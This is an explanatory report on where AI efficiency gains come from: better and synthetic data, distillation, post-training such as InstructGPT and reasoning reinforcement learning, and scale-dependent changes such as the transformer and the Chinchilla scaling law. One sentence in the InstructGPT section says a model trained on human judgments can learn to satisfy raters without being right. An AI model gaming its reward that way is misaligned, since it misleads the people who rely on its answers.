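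The mix of sources in the training data also matters. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute, according to a commenter on a post by Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books. Byrnes thinks the books may explain the result, though DeepMind may also have had better methods that it kept secret.

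Developers can also have a model rephrase existing text or write new training text, known as synthetic data. The usual example is Microsoft's Phi series, small models trained largely on filtered and synthetic text. Ho cites Phi as evidence that such data can save a lot of compute, but gives no figure.

### The case that most progress is data progress

Ho takes much of this explanation from Beren Millidge (2025), *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Millidge compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, which has a nearly identical architecture and training setup but performs far worse. He attributes the difference almost entirely to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions resembling the benchmarks. He says Llama 2 probably retains more information that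 nobody tests for, such as the contents of obscure forum posts from 2008.

Companies also pay doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, at around $1 billion each. Compute figures exclude this spending. If a company buys expert examples and then needs less compute, its measured efficiency rises even if its total costs do not fall.

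Millidge offers no measurements and calls his evidence "theoretically just vibes". His main comparison also mixes data quality with quantity, because Qwen3's training set is both larger and better. Extra tokens add to training compute, so only the improvement in quality counts as an efficiency gain. However, his argument fits the finding by Zhang, Jin and colleagues that recent models beat the older compute trend in mathematics but not on most other benchmarks.

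Whether a gain counts as data or algorithmic progress depends partly on definitions. A commenter on Byrnes's post would count synthetic data as algorithmic progress because better algorithms produce it. The classifier used to build UltraFineWeb could also be counted either way.

### An experiment that varied data and methods separately

Millidge proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a similar experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, it chose one public training recipe and one public text collection, then trained small models on combinations of the two, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. It tried several model sizes for each combination to find the best balance between parameters and tokens, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

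| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total compute saving | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Newer text | 12-fold | 1.51 |
| Newer recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15-fold | 1.57 |

Newer text saved about three times as much compute as the newer recipe, but the two savings overlap. Changing both produced a 15-fold gain, far less than the 44-fold gain expected if the savings were independent. The researchers describe the effects as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but effects that add up in a test score need not multiply when converted into compute.

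A 15-fold gain also leaves most of the supposed millionfold gain unexplained. One reason may be that the experiment was small. Gopher's training used 50,000 times as much compute as the experiment's largest budget. The researchers think newer recipes matter more in large runs, where they prevent training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. They also suspect that careful filtering helps large models less. A large model can absorb lower-quality text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times.

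Both effects would make data less important at the frontier than in this experiment. But the experiment included no synthetic or expert-written data and no difficult programming tests, so it missed some of the ways data may help most. Most of the newer collections are also selections from the same archive, Common Crawl, which limits how much developers can improve them.

### Byrnes's breakdown

In a post that divides progress into five categories, Steven Byrnes reached a similar view of training methods. He wrote the post quickly, says he has never trained a language model, and revised it heavily in February 2026 after criticism.

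| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Network design, training procedure | Under 10-fold since 2018, beyond the transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
| Longer inputs | Attention that needs less memory | Important, but no figure |
| Fitting software to hardware | Faster attention code, fewer digits per number | Perhaps 20-fold over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
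| Data | Expert examples, synthetic text, distillation | Important for benchmarks, but no figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, images | Not really an efficiency gain |

Byrnes's tenfold limit for core methods combines a two- to threefold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5-fold from five smaller changes, and a guessed twofold gain from everything else. A commenter, who drafted the reply with Anthropic's Claude, listed many newer techniques that this left out and credited one of them, the Muon optimizer, with a twofold gain by itself. Before the revision, Byrnes's estimate was three- to fivefold.

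The same critic objected to the first version of the post allowing up to a 20-fold gain from hardware improvements. The share of a chip's maximum speed that large training runs achieve has hardly changed. It was 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The highest figure the critic cited was 55%, less than twice the lowest.

Byrnes accepted the data and rewrote that part. He now argues that engineers work hard just to keep utilisation steady as chips get faster and clusters larger. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. They have achieved a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who also counts the added chips as growth in compute would count part of the gain twice. Higher utilisation also doesn't change the number of operations a training run needs, so it makes training faster and cheaper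 without improving efficiency measured in FLOP.

As a check, Byrnes compared GPT-2 with nanochat, a recent small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less than the $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He suggests that cheaper hardware reduced the cost 6-fold, better learning methods 5-fold, software optimisation 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold. He chose these numbers to match the total, so they are only a plausible split. Learning methods and data together give a 40-fold gain, or 1.7-fold a year, close to the 1.57-fold in the small-scale experiment.

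### What a student model learns from its teacher

In theory, distillation can save much more compute than filtering. In ordinary training, the text supplies one correct answer for each prediction. A smaller model (the student) trained by distillation can also learn from the probabilities that a stronger model (the teacher) gives to the other possible answers.

*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of predicting the missing word in "the beginning of a beautiful ___". BERT, a Google language model from 2018, gives high probabilities to "day" and "life", and lower ones to "future", "story" and "world". A student model that copies these probabilities learns about many plausible words from one sentence. A teacher model can also write text for the student to train on.

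DistilBERT has 66 million parameters, 40% fewer than BERT, and scored 77.0 on a set of language tests where BERT scored 79.5. Sanh and colleagues describe this as retaining 97% of BERT's performance. An older model, ELMo, scored 68.7, so DistilBERT kept only about three-quarters of BERT's advantage over ELMo.

Epoch AI reports that training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, a thirty- to fortyfold saving, but this figure is doubtful. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 graphics processors for about 90 hours and compared this with RoBERTa, a later model that took a day on 1,024 processors of the same type. DistilBERT used 2.9% of RoBERTa's processor time, so the 3% may be relative to RoBERTa rather than BERT.

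DistilBERT also started training with half of BERT's trained layers. Starting from random values instead lowered its score by 3.7 points. DistilBERT therefore benefited from some of BERT's training compute, which is not counted in its own training total.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 10^25 FLOP, then uses it to train an equally capable student model with 10^23 FLOP. A study that counts only the student's training finds a 100-fold gain, but the company has used slightly more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

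Running the teacher also takes compute. Training the student takes about 6 operations per student parameter per token, and running the teacher to produce its probabilities for the same token takes about 2 per teacher parameter. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters, running it over all of the student's training text takes about 3.3 times as much compute as training the student.

| Compute counted | FLOP per student | Apparent gain |
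|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.0 × 10^23 | 100-fold |
| Also running the teacher | 4.3 × 10^23 | 23-fold |
| Also training the teacher, shared among 20 students | 9.3 × 10^23 | 11-fold |
| Also training the teacher, for one student | 1.04 × 10^25 | None |

Which row to use depends on the question. Someone who already has the teacher can ignore the compute used to train it, and so can a rival that trains on the teacher's outputs. An estimate for the industry as a whole has to include that compute. Distillation alone does not move the frontier past the teacher.

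In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula for the student's loss and used it to find the best way to divide a compute budget. When the budget included the teacher's training, ordinary training always gave a better model than distillation into a single student. Distillation saved compute only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a limit that rose with the student's size.

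Stronger teachers helped only up to a point, beyond which students could no longer imitate them well and learned less. Some students outperformed their teachers, so a teacher's ability does not strictly limit its student's. But this does not make distillation a way to build the best model from scratch with less compute.

### Whether distillation can keep producing gains

A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that distillation should produce only a one-time gain, because once every company distils its small models, those models improve no faster than the large ones they learn from. Byrnes replied that improvement in the large models is enough to produce a continuing gain at any fixed level of capability. For example, a company that distilled an older model into 100 billion parameters might get the same performance by distilling a newer, better model into 40 billion. He thinks this is the main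 reason the compute needed to run a model of given quality has fallen about threefold a year.

On this account, measured efficiency depends on continued progress at the frontier. If companies use more compute to train better teachers, their small models also improve, and a study that counts only the small models' compute attributes that improvement to better methods. This effect is especially strong in catch-up estimates because they track the models that reach each score with the least training compute.

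### Fast gains without distilled models

Distillation cannot be the whole explanation, because the threefold estimate from text prediction and the sixfold estimate from benchmarks both exclude distilled models. When Ho, Denain and colleagues included those models, the sixfold estimate fell slightly, but it should have risen if distillation were driving it.

Researchers can exclude models they know to be distilled, but they may miss others because developers don't always disclose how they trained a model or where its synthetic text came from. Ho thinks distillation matters less at the frontier, although he sees some chance that OpenAI trained o3 partly on the outputs of GPT-4.5.

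Better data is harder to rule out as a source of measured gains. Byrnes argues that it matters little for the 2024 estimate, because that study measured text prediction rather than benchmark performance. But new data can greatly improve text prediction when it resembles the test data, as it did for the GPT-3-style model trained on Wikipedia and tested on WikiText.

Ho remains unsure whether data and scale-dependent methods together explain how fast the measured gains have been. But he thinks data explains recent progress better than scale-dependent methods do, because models improved over the year before his survey without much growth in training compute. Methods that help only in larger runs would have contributed little that year.

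## Gains from post-training and reinforcement learning for reasoning

Post-training probably also helped models keep improving in the year before Ho's survey, when training compute grew little. On particular tests, single post-training methods have improved results as much as using 5, 10 or even 100 times the training compute would. But it is much harder to convert these individual gains into a yearly rate.

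### Converting a better score into training compute

The hard part of finding a method's compute-equivalent gain is estimating how much extra pre-training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. Ideally, researchers would estimate this by training models of several sizes with and without the method. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and instead estimated it in two ways from published scores.

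In a 2021 experiment on mathematical word problems, a version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

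The second way of estimating the gain assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A later method trained the verifier on human judgments of each reasoning step, which raised the score by 8 percentage points. Without this method, a model with 200 times the compute had scored 20 points higher, so the method's gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

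The straight-line assumption can produce absurd results. When Google fine-tuned PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific text, the 8-billion-parameter version beat the ordinary 540-billion-parameter version on a hard mathematics test, which implies a gain of at least 67. The straight-line assumption puts the gain at 1,700, or at 1.2 million if the model also answers each question many times and submits its most common answer. A very high figure may mean only that extra pre-training does little to improve scores on that test.

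| Method | Test | Gain | Extra training, as a share of pre-training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (prompting the model to reason step by step) | Mathematical word problems | About 9 | None | Up to 10 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Mathematical word problems | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, arithmetic and dates | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
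| Imitating a stronger model's explanations | Range of benchmarks | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Agent that searches among candidate programs | Programming | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |

Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues examined had gains above 5, and Ho's survey for Epoch AI gives the usual range as 5 to 30. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because researchers tend to report the tests on which their methods do best. The figure for chain of thought also depends on the largest version of PaLM, which Google trained on too little text for its size. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models.

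### InstructGPT

OpenAI published InstructGPT in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the team trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. About 40 hired contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

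Contractors who compared the models' answers preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The last stage of training for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

Davidson and colleagues put InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain at following instructions above 3,900. They multiplied a gain of more than 30 from the example answers by a gain of more than 130 from reinforcement learning. They consider the result too optimistic because the test measured exactly what the training had rewarded. The gain was above 130 on a few other language benchmarks, including one for truthfulness, but there was no gain on many others. Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some reading and translation tests, though Ouyang and colleagues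 reduced the damage by mixing pre-training text into that stage.

The same method has a gain of 1, 130 or 3,900, depending on the test. Before the commercial race began, developers had already found large post-training gains that took little compute. Verifiers and chain-of-thought prompting also predate ChatGPT.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

InstructGPT's training relied on human judgments, which are slow to collect and which a model can learn to satisfy without being right. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can check the model's work more reliably, by comparing its final answer with the known one or running its code to see whether it works.

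Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe this training as a loop. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a checker scores them. Each answer, including its reasoning, is called a rollout. Training then makes the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely, and the updated model writes the next batch.

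A widely used version of the method compares each rollout with others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes strongly towards the two correct answers.

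If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the compute it used. This happens in 43% of groups for a problem the model solves 90% of the time, and in 66% for one it solves 95% of the time. Developers therefore need problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and have to keep changing them as the model improves.

When reinforcement learning rewards a model only for its result, the model can develop its own ways of reaching it. Models trained this way, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write long chains of reasoning in which they check their work and change strategy.

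Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new ways of reasoning or makes a model use existing ones more reliably. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Google Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. They measured the share of problems each model solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training most often raised the one-attempt share and lowered the 1,024-attempt share, especially in mathematics.

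In those cases, reinforcement learning mostly reduced the number of attempts the model needed, without widening the range of problems it could solve. But on one planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, the single-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt score from 34% to 51%. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), although 12.7% of its answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model might have used those strategies too if it had answered more often. The experiment ran for only 200 training steps, so it may not show what much longer training can do.

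### The gain from the first reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, August 2025) estimated how much pre-training compute would have given the same improvement as the move to reasoning models. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match o1. They then divided this by the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

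On GPQA Diamond, o1 at its high reasoning setting had a gain of about ninefold. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for other OpenAI models and for two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and a mock version of the AIME contest. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was essentially the older one with reasoning training. The Claude estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10, and were broadly similar to those for OpenAI's models. A tenfold gain is about as large as Ho and colleagues' estimates for the transformer, although those were for text prediction.

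Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked. Reasoning models were hardly better at identifying where photographs were taken or writing fiction, and OpenAI reported little gain from an early version of o1 in personal writing and editing. One explanation is that a program can't easily check a short story, so developers have no clear reward to train on. But reasoning models did well on a test of creative, open-ended answers, which doesn't fully fit this explanation. Benchmarks also tend to consist of questions with checkable answers, so the share of ordinary work that benefits less from reasoning could be well above 10%.

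Fitting one curve to older and newer models together counts some of the improvement from better methods as an effect of compute, so the curve may understate the gain from reasoning. OpenAI also hasn't published exactly how the models are related. Ho and Berg also compared o3 with GPT-4o, but o3 may have been built from GPT-4.1.

The largest problem is that reasoning models use more compute for every answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied this by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg compared the model's scores with and without extended thinking and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributes a factor of about 3.2. The factor for training also includes some extra inference, since the newer model wrote longer answers even with extended thinking turned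 off.

### Moving cost from training to use

To see how this trade affects total compute, suppose a developer has a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Reasoning training makes its answers ten times as long and adds 20% to its training compute, which Ho and Berg consider a likely upper limit for the models they studied. The developer could instead get the same scores by increasing pre-training compute tenfold, split evenly between more parameters and more text. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token.

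| | Reasoning model | Larger model without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 316 billion |
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Tokens per answer | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Compute per answer | 2.0 × 10^15 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP |
| Total after 1 billion answers | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total after 100 billion answers | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

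The reasoning model takes about eight times less compute to train but three times more to answer a question. Total compute is equal after about 39 billion answers, which a service answering a billion questions a day would reach in under six weeks. After that, the reasoning model has used more compute in total, but a study that measures only training compute would still record a large gain in efficiency.

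A developer who needs only a few answers, such as a researcher working on a hard proof, keeps nearly all of the saving in training compute, while the developer of a popular chatbot loses much of it to the later cost of running the model. Developers can limit this cost by using long reasoning only for questions that need it, and cheaper inference also reduces it. Scher's comparison of two Qwen models illustrates the trade-off between training and inference, because training compute and the cost of running the tests changed by the same factor in opposite directions.

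Some post-training methods improve performance without increasing inference compute. InstructGPT used no more compute per token than GPT-3, and inference compute was also unchanged for the tool-using model in Davidson and colleagues' table. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 can therefore be a tenfold saving in compute with one method but mostly a shift of compute from training to inference with another.

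### One step or a continuing rate

How much a tenfold gain adds to yearly progress depends on how often gains of that size occur. One every two years contributes 3.2-fold a year, while one every four years contributes only 1.8-fold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that leading companies regularly find methods that multiply the value of their compute, often by about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Reasoning training would be one of the rare tenfold gains, so its size is a poor guide to progress in a normal year.

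Gains might continue if developers spend more compute on reinforcement learning. At first they spent very little on it. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* estimates that this stage of DeepSeek-R1's training cost about $1 million, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pre-training a model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts reinforcement learning for a related DeepSeek model at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. It also reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

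Repeated increases in reinforcement learning soon add substantially to total training compute. If pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 3.75, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total by only about a third, from 103.75 to 137.5. Another tenfold increase raises it to 475, about 3.5 times as much. Even someone who counted all the compute could mistake the first increase for a gain in efficiency, but the second would clearly require much more compute.

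Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* forecast in 2025 that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach that of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5, fitted the first part of this pattern. Epoch AI reported that September that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling post-training for a smaller model.

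### How better recipes change the curve

Better reinforcement learning methods are the other possible source of continuing gains. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one processor) comparing recipes, mostly for an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. They fitted each recipe's results with this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solves beforehand. A is the ceiling R approaches as C grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

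Some changes mainly made training faster. Letting the model keep writing answers while the training software updated its parameters reduced idle time but barely changed the ceiling. Other changes raised the ceiling. The software that wrote the answers and the software that trained the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

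When a change raises the ceiling, its compute saving depends on the target. If the two curves are otherwise identical, the formula gives this saving for reaching a score R:

saving = ((0.61 − R) / (0.52 − R))^(1/B)

With B set to 2, close to some of the fitted values, the saving is 1.3-fold at a score of 0.40, 2.3-fold at 0.50 and nearly 10-fold at 0.519. The old recipe can't reach scores above 0.52. Erdil and Besiroglu encountered the same problem with image models. The problem is worse for reinforcement learning, because the ceilings are low enough for ordinary training runs to approach them.

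The gains also overlap. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, then removed them one at a time. Without the higher numerical precision, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, although a larger mixture-of-experts model did worse. Most other removals also left the performance ceiling nearly unchanged and only slowed training. Multiplying the separately measured gains would therefore overestimate the combined gain.

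A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run using the combined recipe closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Cheng and colleagues had more mixed results when they fitted similar curves to their own models, as the accuracy of the predictions depended on the training problems and the test.

### Faster rollouts and fewer rollouts

In September 2026, Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 published methods for making reinforcement learning for reasoning more efficient. Some speed up rollouts, the answers a model generates during training, for example by keeping processors busy while the longest answers finish. Others reduce the number of rollouts needed, for example by skipping problems that the model would almost always solve. One method of the second kind made the rollout stage 2.4 times faster and cut the number of rollouts by a factor of up to 3.35, with no loss of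 quality.

Only 12 of the 80 methods have evidence that they both take less compute to run and make learning more efficient. For the rest, it is hard to tell how much they reduce the total compute needed to reach a given level of performance. For instance, a method could halve the compute per rollout but require twice as many rollouts, leaving the total unchanged.

Combining the methods raises the same difficulty as combining recipes. Several of them reduce the same idle time, so a developer who has already removed it with one method gains little from adding another of them. Gholipour and colleagues sorted the methods into seven families and found measurements of the extra gain from combining two families for only two of the 21 possible pairs.

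Many of these gains come from keeping processors busier, so they would not count as algorithmic efficiency measured in FLOP. In earlier measurements that Gholipour and colleagues collected, generating rollouts took roughly 70% to over 90% of each training step's time, partly because processors wait for the longest answers. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, so part of the improvement in their curves comes from keeping processors busier.

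How much a more efficient reinforcement learning recipe reduces total training compute depends on how large that stage is. When reinforcement learning takes 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, making it three times as efficient reduces the total by about 2.4%. If the two stages take equal compute, the same improvement reduces the total by a third. Better recipes therefore save a larger share of the total as companies move compute into post-training, even if researchers discover them no faster than before.

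### The missing yearly rate

To estimate a yearly rate of efficiency gains from post-training, researchers would need to know how much compute each model in a series used in that stage and how well it performed. Ho's survey for Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to fit a reliable trend.

The main published estimate of post-training gains, threefold a year, comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic calls it an "informal estimate" and gives no reasoning for it, and Ho doubts that the company meant it to be taken seriously. It matches the 2024 estimate for pre-training, but the match does not independently support either number. Multiplying the two would give ninefold a year, close to Ho's guess of tenfold, but he did not reach his guess that way.

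In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a better approach, tracking the compute-equivalent gain of the best available post-training methods from year to year. They recommended controlled experiments, with tests chosen in advance and models of different sizes from the same family. The experiments could use open models, so companies would not have to reveal their training compute. But the experiments would miss any methods that companies keep secret.

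## Why some innovations pay off only with more compute

Ho attributed the speed of measured progress to better data and to methods that save little compute in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. If the second explanation is right, an efficiency estimate partly measures how fast training runs are growing, and it would rise as developers built bigger models even if nobody invented new methods.

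The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Hans Gundlach, of MIT, also led the study of prices described earlier. For this paper, his team trained old and new designs side by side to try to account for the 22,000-fold total efficiency gain, and found that most individual inventions explained very little of it.

### The gain as a function of compute

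A compute-equivalent gain is usually given as a single number, on the assumption that a method saves the same proportion of compute in every run. Gundlach and colleagues instead use a function, f(C): if the older method needs compute C to reach a given loss, the newer one needs C/f(C). This function is constant for a scale-independent method, but for a scale-dependent one it changes with C, usually increasing as C grows.

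To find f, the team fitted a curve to each design:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

The unavoidable loss, E, is set at 1.9 for the training text. The exponent α determines how steeply the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. If two designs have the same α, the newer one saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but if the newer one has a larger α, the saving grows without limit as compute increases. A test at a single scale can't show which case applies.

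### Small changes tested one at a time

The team first took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Component | Newer and older versions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network | Before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
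| Normalization | A simpler formula (RMSNorm) instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which tells the model the order of the tokens | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Schedule for the size of training steps | Three common schedules compared | Under 1.05 |

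Each of these changes saves less than half the compute, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. The researchers built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting the normalization, position encoding, activation function and schedule together. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. For the step from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the product of the separate gains is 21.7, and the measured gain was 7.9.

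Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts were not designed for it. Testing components one at a time therefore exaggerates what each has contributed. The size of the shortfall is less certain, because the 1.33 comes from the fitted curves, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, much closer to the prediction.

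The team then included estimates from other studies for changes that they could not test well at this size: twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, threefold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives a total of about 76-fold, which is about 290 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

### From the LSTM to the transformer

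Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied model size. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design and model size. The last column below is calculated from the fitted exponents.

| Design | α | Extra compute needed to halve the avoidable loss |
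|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000-fold |
| "Retro" transformer | 0.089 | 2,400-fold |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700-fold |

The two transformers' curves have nearly the same slope, so the later refinements saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every size tested. The LSTM's curve is much flatter. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. The gap between the same two designs widened because the compute required to reach a lower loss grew faster for the LSTM than for the transformer.

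Earlier studies of differences in slope had mixed results. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference between transformers and a transformer-LSTM hybrid on translation, but they measured how the loss fell with more data, not more compute.

### Correcting the balance between size and data

The other strongly scale-dependent change was the switch from the Kaplan scaling law to the Chinchilla law, which divides compute differently between model size and training text. The law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 implied that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Under that law, a developer with 1,000 times more compute should make the model about 155 times larger and the training text only 6.5 times longer. Under the Chinchilla law, the same developer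 should make the model about 23 times larger and the text 44 times longer.

Gundlach and colleagues did not train models to measure this gain. They assumed that the Chinchilla law is correct, used it to calculate the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule, and then worked out how much compute a properly balanced model would need for the same loss. Their formula gives these savings:

| Compute under Kaplan's rule | Saving from the Chinchilla balance |
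|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | None |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2-fold |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.8-fold |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4-fold |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7.3-fold |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18-fold |

At around 10^19 FLOP, the two rules lead to the same model, so a researcher working at that scale would have seen no benefit from switching. Above that scale, they lead to increasingly different models.

The larger savings overstate what developers gained in practice, because the big models of the time did not follow Kaplan's rule closely. For Gopher's compute, the rule recommends about 720 billion parameters, and the formula gives a 13-fold saving from correcting the rule. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and putting its real size and amount of training text into the same scaling law gives a saving of about fourfold. Ho and colleagues' revised estimate was lower still, 1.6-fold at PaLM's scale.

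### Adding up the gains to 2023

To reconstruct the historical total, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a frontier training run in 2023. The latest copy of the study gives these results:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
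| Scale-independent changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. Most of the remaining 2.6-fold gain appears to come from mixture-of-experts, for which the team assumed a twofold gain based on other studies. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data and many small inventions could plausibly explain the gap.

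The total has changed between versions of the study, so it needs a date and a scale. An earlier version put it at 6,930. Epoch AI quotes over 20,000 at about 10^23 FLOP, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) gives 21,400 for 2017 to 2025. The theory predicts a larger total at a larger scale, so these figures conflict less than they seem to.

The yearly rate also depends on the period. Gundlach and colleagues spread the 3,360-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives 2.1-fold a year, and compare it with 2.8-fold from Ho and colleagues. But Ho and colleagues' total covers only nine years. Over nine years, the 3,360-fold gain comes to about 2.5-fold a year, and Ho and colleagues' total comes to about threefold.

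The reconstruction probably underestimates the efficiency gain for the largest models because it uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That figure comes from a long-run trend line through notable models, but Gopher had used almost 40 times as much compute in 2021. On the same curves, the companies with the biggest training runs gained more than 3,360-fold.

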